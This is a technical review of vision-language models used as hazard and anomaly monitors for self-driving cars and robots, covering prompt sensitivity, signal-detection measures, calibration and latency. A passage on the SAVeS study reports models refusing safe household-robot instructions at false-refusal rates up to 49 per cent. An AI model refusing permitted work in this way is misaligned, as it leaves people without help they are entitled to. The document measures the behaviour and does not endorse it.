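| Gemma-4-12B | Untrained | Trained to decline | Trained to decline and mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without enough evidence | 30% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Handled both versions correctly | 44% | 81% | 82% |
| Marked all the evidence | 43% | 50% | 73% |

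Training the model to mark the evidence improved its marks but hardly changed its answers. The test used new scenes, but its questions followed the same patterns as the training questions, so the gain may be smaller when evidence is missing in some other way. A vehicle also needs a rule for when the model declines to answer. If the vehicle treats this as an alarm, it may stop often in fog, but if it treats it as a pass, the monitor is useless there.

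Repeated sampling and voting have less evidence behind them. Semantic Lookout takes the majority of three answers, but its test did not measure what the vote added. If each answer is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority of three is correct with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If errors were independent, a majority vote of three answers would raise an accuracy of 70 per cent to 78, but lower one of 40 per cent to 35. In practice the errors are not independent. If the image encoding has lost a pedestrian, all three answers are likely to miss them.

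A second sensor or detector can add information that the VLM lacks. In Farooq and colleagues' robot test, Qwen recognised more of the potentially unsafe frames when it also had laser-scanner and motion data. Correct object lists removed most of the 2023 driving monitor's false alarms.

Some designs leave the search for hazards to conventional software. *COOOL* (2024) provides a benchmark of 200 dashcam videos with hazards that ordinary training labels often omit, such as kangaroos, plastic bags and smoke. The system in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* identified hazards using their distance from the car and an image classifier, and used a VLM only to describe them. It came second among 32 teams and reduced the relative error by 33 per cent compared with the baseline. That figure covers the whole system, including a part that detects the driver's reaction, so the benefit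 of limiting the VLM to description is uncertain.

The rule for combining the two systems affects both missed hazards and false alarms. Suppose a VLM reports 80 per cent of hazards and a detector independently confirms 90 per cent of those. If an alarm requires both, the detection rate falls to 72 per cent, but many invented objects are also filtered out. If either can raise an alarm, the combined system misses fewer hazards but produces the false alarms of both. A laser scanner can show that there is no car where the VLM reports one, but its distance measurements cannot distinguish a real stop sign from a picture of one on a billboard.

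## How far does the verdict depend on the wording of the prompt?

Designers can make a monitor raise more or fewer alarms by rewording the prompt alone. A typical prompt gives the model a role, defines an anomaly or a hazard, and specifies the form of the answer. Each of these can affect the number of alarms, and designers seldom know by how much until they test it.

The prompt that Elhafsi and colleagues wrote in 2023 for a robot arm openly encourages the model to raise alarms. The arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls, and the model had to flag any object that resembled a block or bowl "just in case". It flagged 86 per cent of the objects chosen to look similar and 16 per cent of the others. The researchers did not test the prompt without "just in case", so the effect of that phrase is unknown. Even with the phrase included, the model did not flag a light brown fedora when the task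 involved an orange bowl, because it treated light brown and orange as different colours.

### Order and examples

Rearranging the list of objects in the prompt reversed two of the 2023 driving monitor's verdicts, although the order should make no difference. One plausible reason is that the model wrote about the objects one at a time, so its comments on the first became part of the input for the rest. The researchers picked two scenes that the monitor had got wrong, so the result does not show how often order matters. A designer could find out by running each test scene with its objects listed in several random orders and counting the changed verdicts.

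Worked examples had a broader effect. The model's explanations often closely followed the reasoning in the driving prompt's examples, with little analysis of the new scene. Without examples, its answers were more original but less relevant and less reliable. Elhafsi and colleagues left examples out of the robot-arm prompt to avoid this imitation.

Copying might also help explain why the driving monitor raised so many false alarms at ordinary traffic lights, since the only anomaly in its worked example was the green balloon. But faulty object descriptions caused many of these alarms, and nobody tested the prompt with a different example.

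### Answers that a program cannot read

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompts with Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B on 2,162 still images of roads, 79 per cent of which showed damage. The model was compressed to store each weight in either 4 or 8 bits. The detailed prompt listed types of damage, such as potholes, and required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. The other two were a shortened version and a minimal one.

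| Weights and prompt | Damaged roads flagged | Clean roads flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, detailed | 47% | 38% | 60% |
| 4-bit, shortened | 6% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 8-bit, detailed | 45% | 33% | 59% |
| 8-bit, shortened | 13% | 41% | 20% |
| Either, minimal | no readable answers | no readable answers | 0% |

With the minimal prompt, every answer lacked the tags that the scoring program needed, so the F1 of zero does not measure the model's judgement. In the same paper's video test, the model answered in at most three tokens and the program could read the verdicts, so short answers can work.

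The shortened prompt had opposite effects on the two versions of the model. The 4-bit version rarely raised an alarm, flagging only 100 images, but 98 of them did show damage. The 8-bit version flagged clean roads three times as often as damaged ones, which is worse than guessing. F1 is low for both versions and does not distinguish them. It is also a poor guide on this test set, because a program that labelled every road damaged would have scored 88 per cent.

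The paper's methods section describes minimal prompts as faster and no less robust, but in its results the detailed prompt was the most accurate and slightly faster than the others.

### Readiness to raise an alarm

A prompt can change how well a model tells dangerous scenes from safe ones, or only how much evidence it requires before it raises an alarm. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of human perception, separates the two. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models that decide whether to act. If H is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

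d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a model that guesses and rises as it separates the two kinds of scene better. The criterion, c, is positive for a model that is reluctant to raise alarms and negative for one that raises them readily.

Indukuri and colleagues ran the same images through three kinds of prompt, so their hazard test suits this analysis. The "direct" prompt told the model to identify sources of harm, assess irregularities and answer. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for these steps one at a time, and the third prompt gave four example images with answers. The false-alarm rates, d′ and c below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

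| Model | Prompt | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 95% | 43% | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chain-of-thought | 97% | 40% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Worked examples | 90% | 23% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Direct | 89% | 27% | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Chain-of-thought | 96% | 36% | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Worked examples | 88% | 19% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
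| Mistral Large | Direct | 94% | 58% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Mistral Large | Chain-of-thought | 97% | 50% | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Mistral Large | Worked examples | 80% | 23% | 1.6 | 0.0 |

For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, chain-of-thought and worked examples gave almost the same d′. The examples nearly halved the false alarms, but the models also missed more hazards, mainly because they raised alarms less readily. Across the study, all six models caught 96 to 99 per cent of hazards with chain-of-thought, at a precision of 60 to 73 per cent, compared with 79 to 90 per cent with worked examples, at a precision of 75 to 82 per cent. The first chain-of-thought question, which covers anything that "could cause immediate harm", may explain some of the difference.

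Mistral Large caught slightly more hazards and raised fewer false alarms when the prompt changed from direct to chain-of-thought. With only about 220 images on each side, though, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

F1 can hide this kind of shift. Chain-of-thought raised the anomaly-label F1 of the smallest model, Ministral 3B, from 0.46 to 0.68, but its precision rose only from 56 to 57 per cent. Half of the test images were anomalous, so calling every image anomalous would have given an F1 of 0.67.

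In the 2024 air-taxi results, chain-of-thought prompting halved GPT-3.5's false alarms, but its d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.5, so the reduction came mainly from diverting the aircraft less often overall. GPT-4's d′ rose from 1.9 to 2.5 with chain-of-thought.

Researchers can shift the criterion without changing the prompt. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) studied a VLM that judged photographs of buildings after earthquakes. It flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. When a pattern of internal activity associated with fear was strengthened, the model flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings, but the published d′ and c imply that it also flagged about 10 of the others. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.5 to 1.0.

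### More labels, different examples

On Choi and colleagues' overreaction test, models were more accurate on average with Indukuri and colleagues' four-label prompt than with the original choice between dangerous and safe (p = 0.0022). The models may not have become better at recognising danger, because they started with a strong bias towards alarm, and reducing such a bias raises accuracy even if d′, their ability to tell danger from safety, stays the same. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in the other direction. Making models readier to act raised accuracy for those that had been too reluctant and lowered it for those that had already been too ready.

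The four worked examples that had improved precision on Indukuri and colleagues' own images did poorly on this older set, especially with Ministral 14B. The examples came from the researchers' own data, so the models may have learned from them what counts as a hazard in that data set.

### Thirteen versions of one question

The closest thing to a paraphrase test is a study of surveillance video. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) wrote one prompt and had ChatGPT and Gemini models write twelve more. All thirteen asked whether a short video showed abnormal human behaviour. They tested each prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with and without a list of anomalies to look for, such as fighting or theft. The table gives detection rates for four of the wordings on three-second clips from two collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD.

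| Wording | ShanghaiTech | ShanghaiTech, with list | CHAD | CHAD, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 5% | 36% | 8% | 7% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, medium length | 4% | 53% | 7% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, long | 3% | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, short | 18% | 48% | 12% | 31% |

The same model wrote the second and third prompts to mean the same thing, and both had the same list attached, but six times as many anomalies were caught with one as with the other on ShanghaiTech. That prompt did slightly worse than the other on CHAD, so results from one set of cameras would have been a poor guide to choosing a prompt for the other.

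The list of anomalies usually helped more than any rewording. With the medium-length prompt, it also lowered precision on ShanghaiTech from 100 to 81 per cent, so the model had become more likely to raise an alarm. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model had recognised many of the anomalies but was not confident enough to report them. But the list also gave the model the labellers' view of what was abnormal in the videos. Designers of a semantic anomaly monitor can't write a complete list like this, because the monitor is meant to catch cases they did not foresee.

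### Leading questions

Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026), in *SAVeS*, tested whether models refuse household-robot instructions that the scene makes dangerous. In one experiment, they drew red circles on the images and told Qwen3-VL-8B to focus on them. The model refused 73 per cent of the dangerous instructions and 39 per cent of the safe ones. When the prompt mentioned circles but not their colour, it refused 46 and 18 per cent. The images were the same, and the model's ability to distinguish dangerous instructions from safe ones (d′) hardly changed, from 0.9 to 0.8, so the word "red" seems mainly to have made it more cautious. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's main comparison gives a much lower false-refusal rate, 16 per cent, for a very similar set-up.

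Adding red circles and an instruction to focus on them affected commercial models differently. Gemini 3 Flash refused 84 per cent of the dangerous instructions, up from 58 per cent, while its false refusals fell slightly, from 15 to 13 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 61 per cent of the dangerous instructions, up from 27 per cent, but its false refusals rose from 21 to 49 per cent. It named the right hazard in only 10 per cent of the dangerous scenes, about the same as before.

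The circles also gave the models help that a robot would not have, because the researchers chose where to put them. When another VLM chose which objects to mark, correct refusals rose only from 34 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and fell from 31 to 25 per cent for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

A false statement in the prompt can be more harmful than a suggestive word. *Tone Matters* (2026) cites evidence that VLMs endorse false claims about an image when the question takes them for granted. For this reason, the driving benchmark in *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes deliberately wrong scene descriptions. The same error could occur in a monitor that combines an image with an automatically generated object list if the list includes a billboard that isn't there.

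Describing the robot's task in the prompt can raise or lower accuracy. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a longer prompt with task descriptions and examples lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy at recognising hazards from 61 to 44 per cent when the model also received data about the scene. With images alone, the longer prompt raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 35 to 49 per cent. Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none. None of these studies changed only the stated role, such as "fault monitor" or "safety inspector", so the effect of the role alone remains unknown.

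### Captions instead of questions

Monitors based on embeddings also depend on wording, but differently. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined a safety score computed by comparing camera images from a simulated racing car with four captions describing safety and four describing danger. The score fell for about twenty steps before a collision, as a good warning signal should.

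Negating the four safe captions barely changed the fall in the score, which was 0.51 standard deviations with the negated captions and 0.53 with the originals. With captions about unrelated scenes, the score rose instead. The fall was larger when hazards were far away than when they were near. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how much the image resembles a car on a racetrack, which the original and negated captions all mention. With a score like this, adding "not" to a caption does not reliably reverse its meaning.

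### Testing whether a prompt is better

A new prompt is clearly better if it catches more hazards without raising more false alarms. Usually both rates rise. The designer can then ask what the old prompt would achieve if the monitor also flagged some of the scenes it passes, chosen at random, until the false-alarm rates were equal. If the old rates are H₁ and F₁ and the new false-alarm rate is F₂, its detection rate would be

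H₁ + (1 − H₁)(F₂ − F₁) / (1 − F₁).

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the red-circle test, the formula gives 53 per cent. The model achieved 61 per cent, a difference of about five scenes out of 67. For the layered prompts that Brusnicki and colleagues used on road images, the formula gives 72 per cent but the actual figure was 94, so those prompts did more than make the model more likely to report an anomaly.

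Varying the alarm threshold for both prompts and comparing their detection rates at every false-alarm rate is a stronger test than checking that they beat random alarms. It is also more reliable than comparing d′ from a single pair of rates, because that calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally for normal and anomalous cases. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this assumption failed for each of three language models answering factual questions, so small differences in d′ between prompts may not be meaningful.

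The choice of scenes is just as important. On ordinary construction photographs, one of the models in Zhou's excavator study caught 93 per cent of the hazards but judged only 11 per cent of the safe scenes to be safe. Zhou recommends testing on matched pairs like those in the study. Asking which scene in a pair is more dangerous prevents a model's general tendency to raise alarms from affecting the comparison. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark of indoor hazards, similarly adds questions with four plausible assessments, only one of which fits the image.

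The test scenes should also be new to whoever wrote the prompt, and each prompt should be tested in several paraphrases. If the results vary as much between paraphrases of the same prompt as they do between the old and new prompts, the designer may only have found a lucky wording.

### Fixing the operating point

Unlike the older detectors in the 2023 driving test, the language model had no numerical threshold to adjust. One way to add one is to have the model answer in a single word and read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The monitor then calculates

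L = ln [P("hazard") / P("safe")]

and raises an alarm when L exceeds a threshold t. Taking whichever answer is more probable amounts to setting t at zero, and nothing guarantees that this is the right level. Runwal and colleagues did this in their tests and say that a deployed system would need calibration.

The designer can calibrate the monitor as in AESOP, by setting the threshold t at a high percentile of the scores for ordinary scenes, using the exact prompt and the vehicle's own cameras. The designer then needs a separate set of hazards to measure the detection rate at that threshold. Even if the monitor catches every hazard in the set, there must be at least 29 independent cases to claim with 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 90 per cent of similar hazards.

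Some commercial services do not return answer probabilities. A model that writes out its reasoning first may also give its final answer a probability close to 1, which leaves little room to adjust the alarm threshold. In either case, the designer can ask the model several times and use the share of "hazard" answers as the score, although this adds delay. The designer can also require two prompts to indicate a hazard before the system raises an alarm. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a driving monitor with a separate threshold for each text prompt. When an alarm required both a general "hazard" prompt and a more specific one to meet their thresholds, the monitor still raised an alarm in every hazard video and raised none in 70 per cent of the others.

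A less dependable adjustment is to tell the model how common hazards are. In *Represented but misread* (2026), five of six models trained as assistants overreacted to this kind of statement when judging texts, shifting their answers by 1.3 to 3.9 times the benchmark amount. Changing the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, also has a drawback, because Cacioli found that it changed sensitivity as well as the criterion.

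Any threshold applies only to one combination of model and prompt. Dong and colleagues tested two same-sized releases of Mistral-Small-24B on text questions about whether to use a household tool. One release answered yes too rarely and the other too often. A designer should therefore freeze the full prompt, including the examples, the order of the list and the program that reads the answers, and repeat the calibration whenever the model changes.

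The repeat should include reversed questions, such as "Is this scene safe?" alongside "Is this scene dangerous?" A model that prefers the word "no" will raise false alarms on the first question and miss hazards on the second. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models this way, and in four of them this preference explained most or all of the apparent reluctance to act.

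## Does a strange scene mean that the robot will act wrongly?

In their 2023 test with a simulated robot arm, Elhafsi and colleagues could compare the language model's alarms with the arm's actual failures. The arm had to put two coloured blocks into bowls. Its controller, CLIPort, is a learned policy, a network that turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements. It had learned a wide range of tabletop tasks by imitating demonstrations.

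In 250 trials, the table also held a neutral object that looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, such as a honey dipper. In another 250, it held a confusing one, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The language model received an accurate description of the table from the simulator, along with the prompt that encouraged it to over-flag.

| | Person | Language model | Autoencoder |
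|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing objects flagged | 100% | 86% | 51% |
| Neutral objects flagged | 0% | 16% | 24% |

The autoencoder, an older kind of detector, is a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images but rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The language model came much closer to human judgement than the autoencoder did.

### Agreement with people did not predict failure

The paper also gives the number of flagged and unflagged trials in which the arm failed to put both blocks into bowls. The failure rates below are calculated from those counts.

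| Object on the table | Failures when the model raised an alarm | Failures when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing | 113 of 216 (52%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Neutral | 17 of 39 (44%) | 97 of 211 (46%) |
| Both together | 130 of 255 (51%) | 120 of 245 (49%) |

With a confusing object on the table, the arm failed more often when the model had not raised an alarm. Only 34 trials had no alarm, so the difference may be due to chance, but the alarms clearly did not help to predict failure. The researchers point out that many failures came with an alarm. With confusing objects, however, the model raised an alarm in 83 per cent of the failures and 90 per cent of the successes.

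A person's judgement would have been only slightly more useful. The arm failed in 54 per cent of the trials with a confusing object and 46 per cent of those with a neutral one. Suppose that the neutral trials show how often the arm fails for reasons unrelated to resemblance, and that resemblance causes additional failures independently with probability c. Then

1 − 0.54 = (1 − 0.46)(1 − c),

which gives a c of about 0.16 with the unrounded rates. On this simple model, resemblance alone would spoil about one trial in six. Most of the failures had some other cause, and the arm often failed even with no extra object on the table.

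CLIPort also put both blocks away in 114 of the 250 trials with a confusing object. It had handled many of these objects in other tasks during training, but the language model had no information about that.

The simulated car in the driving test obeyed every sign and signal it detected, and a designer can explain that weakness briefly in a prompt. Nobody can describe as briefly when a learned policy like CLIPort will fail.

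### Unfamiliar situations that a robot can handle

Detectors that compare a scene with past experience have the same problem. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated robots close a box with three lids. When the boxes had unfamiliar proportions, the robots still succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts, but all three embedding detectors raised an alarm in each of those successes. On familiar boxes, the same detectors had raised no alarm in at least 95 per cent of the successes.

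Unfamiliarity predicted failure better in another task, in which the robot pushed a T-shaped block into position. An embedding detector did well there because strange shapes happened to coincide with failures. To find out whether this holds for a particular robot, a designer has to record what it does in unfamiliar situations.

One remedy is to check the policy's own uncertainty as well. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only if recent images are unfamiliar and the planned movements are uncertain. It measures uncertainty by having the policy generate many possible movements for the same image, then checking whether they cluster around a few clear plans or scatter. A wide spread alone isn't a bad sign, because a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side.

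Across five simulated and real tasks, raising an alarm when either signal fired caught all the failures but falsely flagged 95 per cent of the successful runs. Requiring both signals to fire caught 91 per cent of the failures and still falsely flagged 35 per cent of the successful runs.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, use a VLM for the second check. When their anomaly detector flags an image, the VLM, Qwen2.5-7B, receives it with a matching image from a successful demonstration, a description of the task and a map of the suspicious areas. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless, like a person walking past in the background, or as a failure, like a spilled cup. The researchers report failure-detection accuracy 17 per cent higher than existing methods on their collection of household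 and factory tasks. In an example soldering run, the VLM dismissed some false alarms but also a few real failures.

Policies can sometimes recover from anomalies without help. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, a general-purpose policy had to put an apple-like object into a bowl. Its success rate fell below 50 per cent when the researchers introduced anomalies, but it sometimes recovered, usually by moving slowly while the anomaly was present.

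### Judging the scene and the action together

In November 2026, Adejumo and colleagues published a vehicle monitor that evaluates the car's action together with the scene, so a scene with the same billboard can be normal or anomalous depending on what the car does.

The monitor's VLM is first given 2.5 seconds of video, ending 2.5 seconds before the clip does, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. Hiding the ending prevents the model from simply approving whatever the car did. The VLM then receives a sentence describing the car's motion and applies a written rule.

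| Expected action | Motion that the rule accepts |
|---|---|
| Continue | continued or slowed |
| Slow | continued or slowed |
| Stop | stopped or waited |
| Wait | waited |

If e is the expected action, M(e) the set of motions accepted for it, and c the car's motion, the monitor reports an anomaly when

c ∉ M(e).

In one example, a highway billboard shows a red octagon with the word "STOP". The VLM predicts "continue", with the reasoning that nobody would mount a real stop sign on a billboard above a free-flowing highway. According to the motion sentence, the car slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop and stayed there. The rule accepts "continued" or "slowed" but not "stopped", so it flags an anomaly. If the car had only braked to 30 mph and driven on, the rule would not have flagged it, although sudden braking on a highway can also be dangerous.

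The rule also has a fifth category of motion, "moved off", which it does not accept for any of the four expected actions. As written, the rule would flag a car that stopped correctly at a stop sign and then drove on, if its motion was classified as "moved off".

The 112 scenarios cover ten categories, including unusual cargo, reflections, road markings and emergency scenes. The main test used 235 generated clips from 15 families of similar scenes. It compared the two-step monitor with the same VLM judging the whole video in one step. The VLM was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026.

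| | One step, video only | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% (175 of 235) | 83.0% (195 of 235) |
| Anomaly recall (wrong actions caught) | 0.536 (59 of 110) | 0.773 (85 of 110) |
| Proper actions flagged | 7% (9 of 125) | 12% (15 of 125) |

The two-step monitor missed 26 fewer wrong actions and raised 6 more false alarms. The result is promising, but its statistical support is weak. The researchers have no significance test for this comparison because they lack a clip-by-clip record of where the two methods disagreed. They did test a variant in which people marked the best moment to end the video. It corrected 44 of the one-step monitor's errors and introduced 26 new ones (p = 0.041). But that p-value assumes that clips from the same family are independent, and the researchers had chosen a key part of the prompt from more than 30 wordings tested on the same 235 clips.

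Part of the gain may also come from the car's path, which only the two-step monitor receives. On 80 clips, the VLM was right 60 times with video alone, 54 times when it also received the rule and the path as raw numbers, and 67 times when a sentence replaced the numbers. The path therefore helped only when it was put into words. A test to isolate the effect of the action would have to keep the scene fixed and change only the car's motion.

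### Needless reactions and missing reactions

In the scenarios, a car may mistakenly react to something harmless, such as a picture of a stop sign, or fail to react to a real hazard that looks unusual, such as a fire hose full of water. The researchers report separate results for these two mistakes only for the variant with marked decision times. It detected 65 of 70 needless reactions (93 per cent) but only 19 of 40 failures to react (48 per cent).

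The lower figure is more relevant to the robotaxi incidents with fire hoses, flooded roads and school buses, in which cars drove on when they should have stopped. It may be lower partly because the rule treats "continue" and "slow" as interchangeable. If the VLM wrongly outputs "slow" for a flooded road where the car should stop, a car that drives straight into the water passes the check.

Half of this variant's 42 errors came from one family of scenes with murals. On those 31 clips, the monitor was right 10 times and the one-step method 19 times. One type of scene can therefore change the overall result considerably, and 15 families are a small sample of the scenes a car may meet.

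Fine-tuning the first step did not solve this. On groups of scenes left out of training, the fine-tuned version was at most 74 per cent accurate, compared with 82 per cent for the variant that was not fine-tuned. Its accuracy reached 94 per cent when the training and test clips came from the same scenarios, so a test that only changed the weather or background of familiar scenarios would have made fine-tuning look successful.

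### Generated videos and late verdicts

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 generated all the clips, including those based on real incidents. The same model then estimated the car's speed and direction from the generated images, and the researchers regenerated or removed clips with visible faults or unclear motion. Real footage would be less tidy, but a real car measures its own speed and steering, so determining its motion should be easier on the road.

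The proper and wrong versions of a scenario are also separate videos, so they may differ in more than the car's action. If the wrong action tends to appear with a certain kind of lighting or street, a model could partly rely on the lighting or street to tell the versions apart.

The variant of the monitor with marked decision times took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a powerful server, although most clips last only 5 seconds. Even an instant result could come too late, because the monitor evaluates motion that has already happened. A late result matters less when a car has stopped needlessly, for example in front of a billboard, because it can still drive on. But a car that has crossed a fire hose has already done the damage, and one that has passed a stopped school bus has already put the children at risk.

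Adejumo and colleagues suggest checking the path that the car plans to take, which would leave some time to intervene, but they have not tested this. The car may also revise its plan several times a second, so a monitor might flag a plan that the car was about to drop.

### Watching whether the task is getting done

Another way to connect a monitor to the robot's behaviour is to have the monitor check the robot's progress. Agia and colleagues combine two monitors in a system called Sentinel. One looks for erratic movements. The other, a VLM, looks for robots that move smoothly but do not accomplish the task, for example because they have stalled or put an object in the wrong place.

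The check for erratic movements uses the fact that many learned policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. Two successive plans therefore overlap in time. If Dᵢ is the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of plans i and i + 1, the score after n comparisons is

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ.

The system raises an alarm when the cumulative score η exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. A policy that keeps changing its planned actions at random accumulates a high score, even when the scene looks ordinary.

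The VLM receives the video so far, a detailed description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes questions about the video, answers them and decides whether the robot is still likely to finish. The time limit matters because a slow robot halfway through a task can look like one that is stuck.

The researchers tested Sentinel on recordings of a real robot pushing a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

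| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for erratic movements | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Both together | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

These times appear to exclude GPT-4o's replies, which took 14 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency, and they use the faster check to catch sudden failures.

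GPT-4o needed the video to classify the box-closing runs correctly. When it received only the latest image, it classified every successful run as a failure. Without an earlier image of the open lids, it could not detect that the robots had closed them.

The performance of the 2024 VLMs also varied greatly from task to task. The next table covers two simulated tasks, closing a box and covering an object with a cloth.

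| Model, watching video | Box: failures caught | Box: successes flagged | Cloth: failures caught | Cloth: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 9% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 65% | 79% | 16% |

GPT-4o was the best of the three models at the box task but nearly useless at the cloth task. Claude did better at the cloth task with a majority vote over three different prompts, which caught 85 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of successes.

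Newer monitors are faster, but the successful ones have had special training. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 4-billion-parameter VLM using 25 hours of robot recordings and a smaller set of labelled runs. The adapted model identifies the current phase of the task, such as picking up or placing an object, and detects failure and completion. It produces an answer in about a fifth of a second.

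In 40 real trials of two robot arms packing reels, RoboMonitor caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated tool-sorting trials, it caught 11 of 12 failures. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in either test. The researchers had trained it on both tasks, so the results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

For comparison, Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google model from July 2026, received a few labelled examples but no further training. On a harder set of recordings, it identified the phase correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for RoboMonitor. Its average precision in detecting failures was 33 per cent, while RoboMonitor's was 72 per cent. A strong general model still seems to need data from the specific task before it can judge progress reliably.

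### Reading progress from inside the robot

An outside observer has to infer what the robot is doing, but the robot's policy may already contain some of that information. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this on π0.5, an open model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. They recorded the model's internal activity during successful runs and used it to fit a linear formula that estimates what fraction of the task remains.

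If r is this estimate at time t, and successful runs last μ seconds on average, the anomaly score is

s = r − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose successful runs last 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds, 25 per cent of the task should remain. If the robot's internal activity suggests that 60 per cent remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds its threshold. The method needs no examples of failure. A strange background matters only if it changes the estimate of progress.

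The researchers compared monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, the probe reached 0.91. Robometer, a VLM trained to judge robot progress, reached 0.78 without further training and 0.92 after training on this robot's successes and failures. The probe was about 20,000 times faster because it uses activity that the policy had already computed.

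The probe's advantage on a real robot arm is less certain. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that its AUROC for recognising failure at each moment averages 0.78, the highest of all the monitors. But the six task scores they list for it average 0.72. They report an average of 0.69 for an older detector, which measures how unusual the same internal activity is, but its listed scores average 0.76. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans, where it scored 0.26. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans may change the image too little to affect the policy's internal activity.

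The probe also tends to detect failures late. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of successful simulated runs, it had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through, 19 per cent by halfway and 64 per cent by the end. A robot has to fall behind before a progress monitor can detect the delay, so this approach suits a stalled robot arm better than a car approaching a flooded road.

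## Are these monitors fast and accurate enough for vehicles in service?

A car approaching a flooded road needs a warning within a second or two from its onboard computer. In March 2026, Runwal and colleagues tested whether a VLM could provide one. They propose a "semantic observer" that checks the road once or twice a second, alongside the normal driving software. When the observer detects an anomaly with high confidence, it hands control to a separate fail-safe system. The researchers consider half a second per check fast enough because the observer does not steer or brake and, they argue, semantic anomalies develop over seconds.

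The observer uses Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with further training on robotics data, which the researchers also used in their prompt comparison. They report cutting the time per call from about 25 seconds to about 0.5 seconds on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. All the tests used recorded images and video, and none took place in a vehicle.

### From 25 seconds to half a second

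Runwal and colleagues credit the improvement to two changes. The first is quantisation, which stores the model's weights (its learned numbers) in fewer bits. A simple scheme replaces each weight w with

w ≈ s × q,

where q is a small whole number and s is a scale that a group of weights shares. With 4 bits, q can take only 16 values. If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 at 4 bits, so the processor has less data to move, but nearly every weight is slightly wrong.

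The other change concerns attention, the step in which the model relates each token of its input to the others. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ)V,

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, so an input of 2,000 tokens produces 4 million scores. A standard program writes all of them to the graphics card's main memory and then reads them back. FlashAttention2 works through them in small blocks in the faster memory on the chip itself and never stores the full table. Apart from rounding, the result is the same, so this change should not reduce accuracy.

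Quantisation contributed almost nothing to the speed. In the video test, the model took 0.485 seconds per call with FlashAttention2 and weights in BF16, an ordinary 16-bit format, which is already about 50 times faster than 25 seconds. A 4-bit version (NF4) took 0.436 seconds. An 8-bit version was slower, at 0.787 seconds, because the card had to do extra conversions.

Shorter answers may explain part of the speedup. Runwal and colleagues limited the model to three tokens in the video test, but they do not say how many it generated in the 25-second baseline. They also do not report accuracy for NVFP4, the 4-bit format they used to reach their headline figure of half a second.

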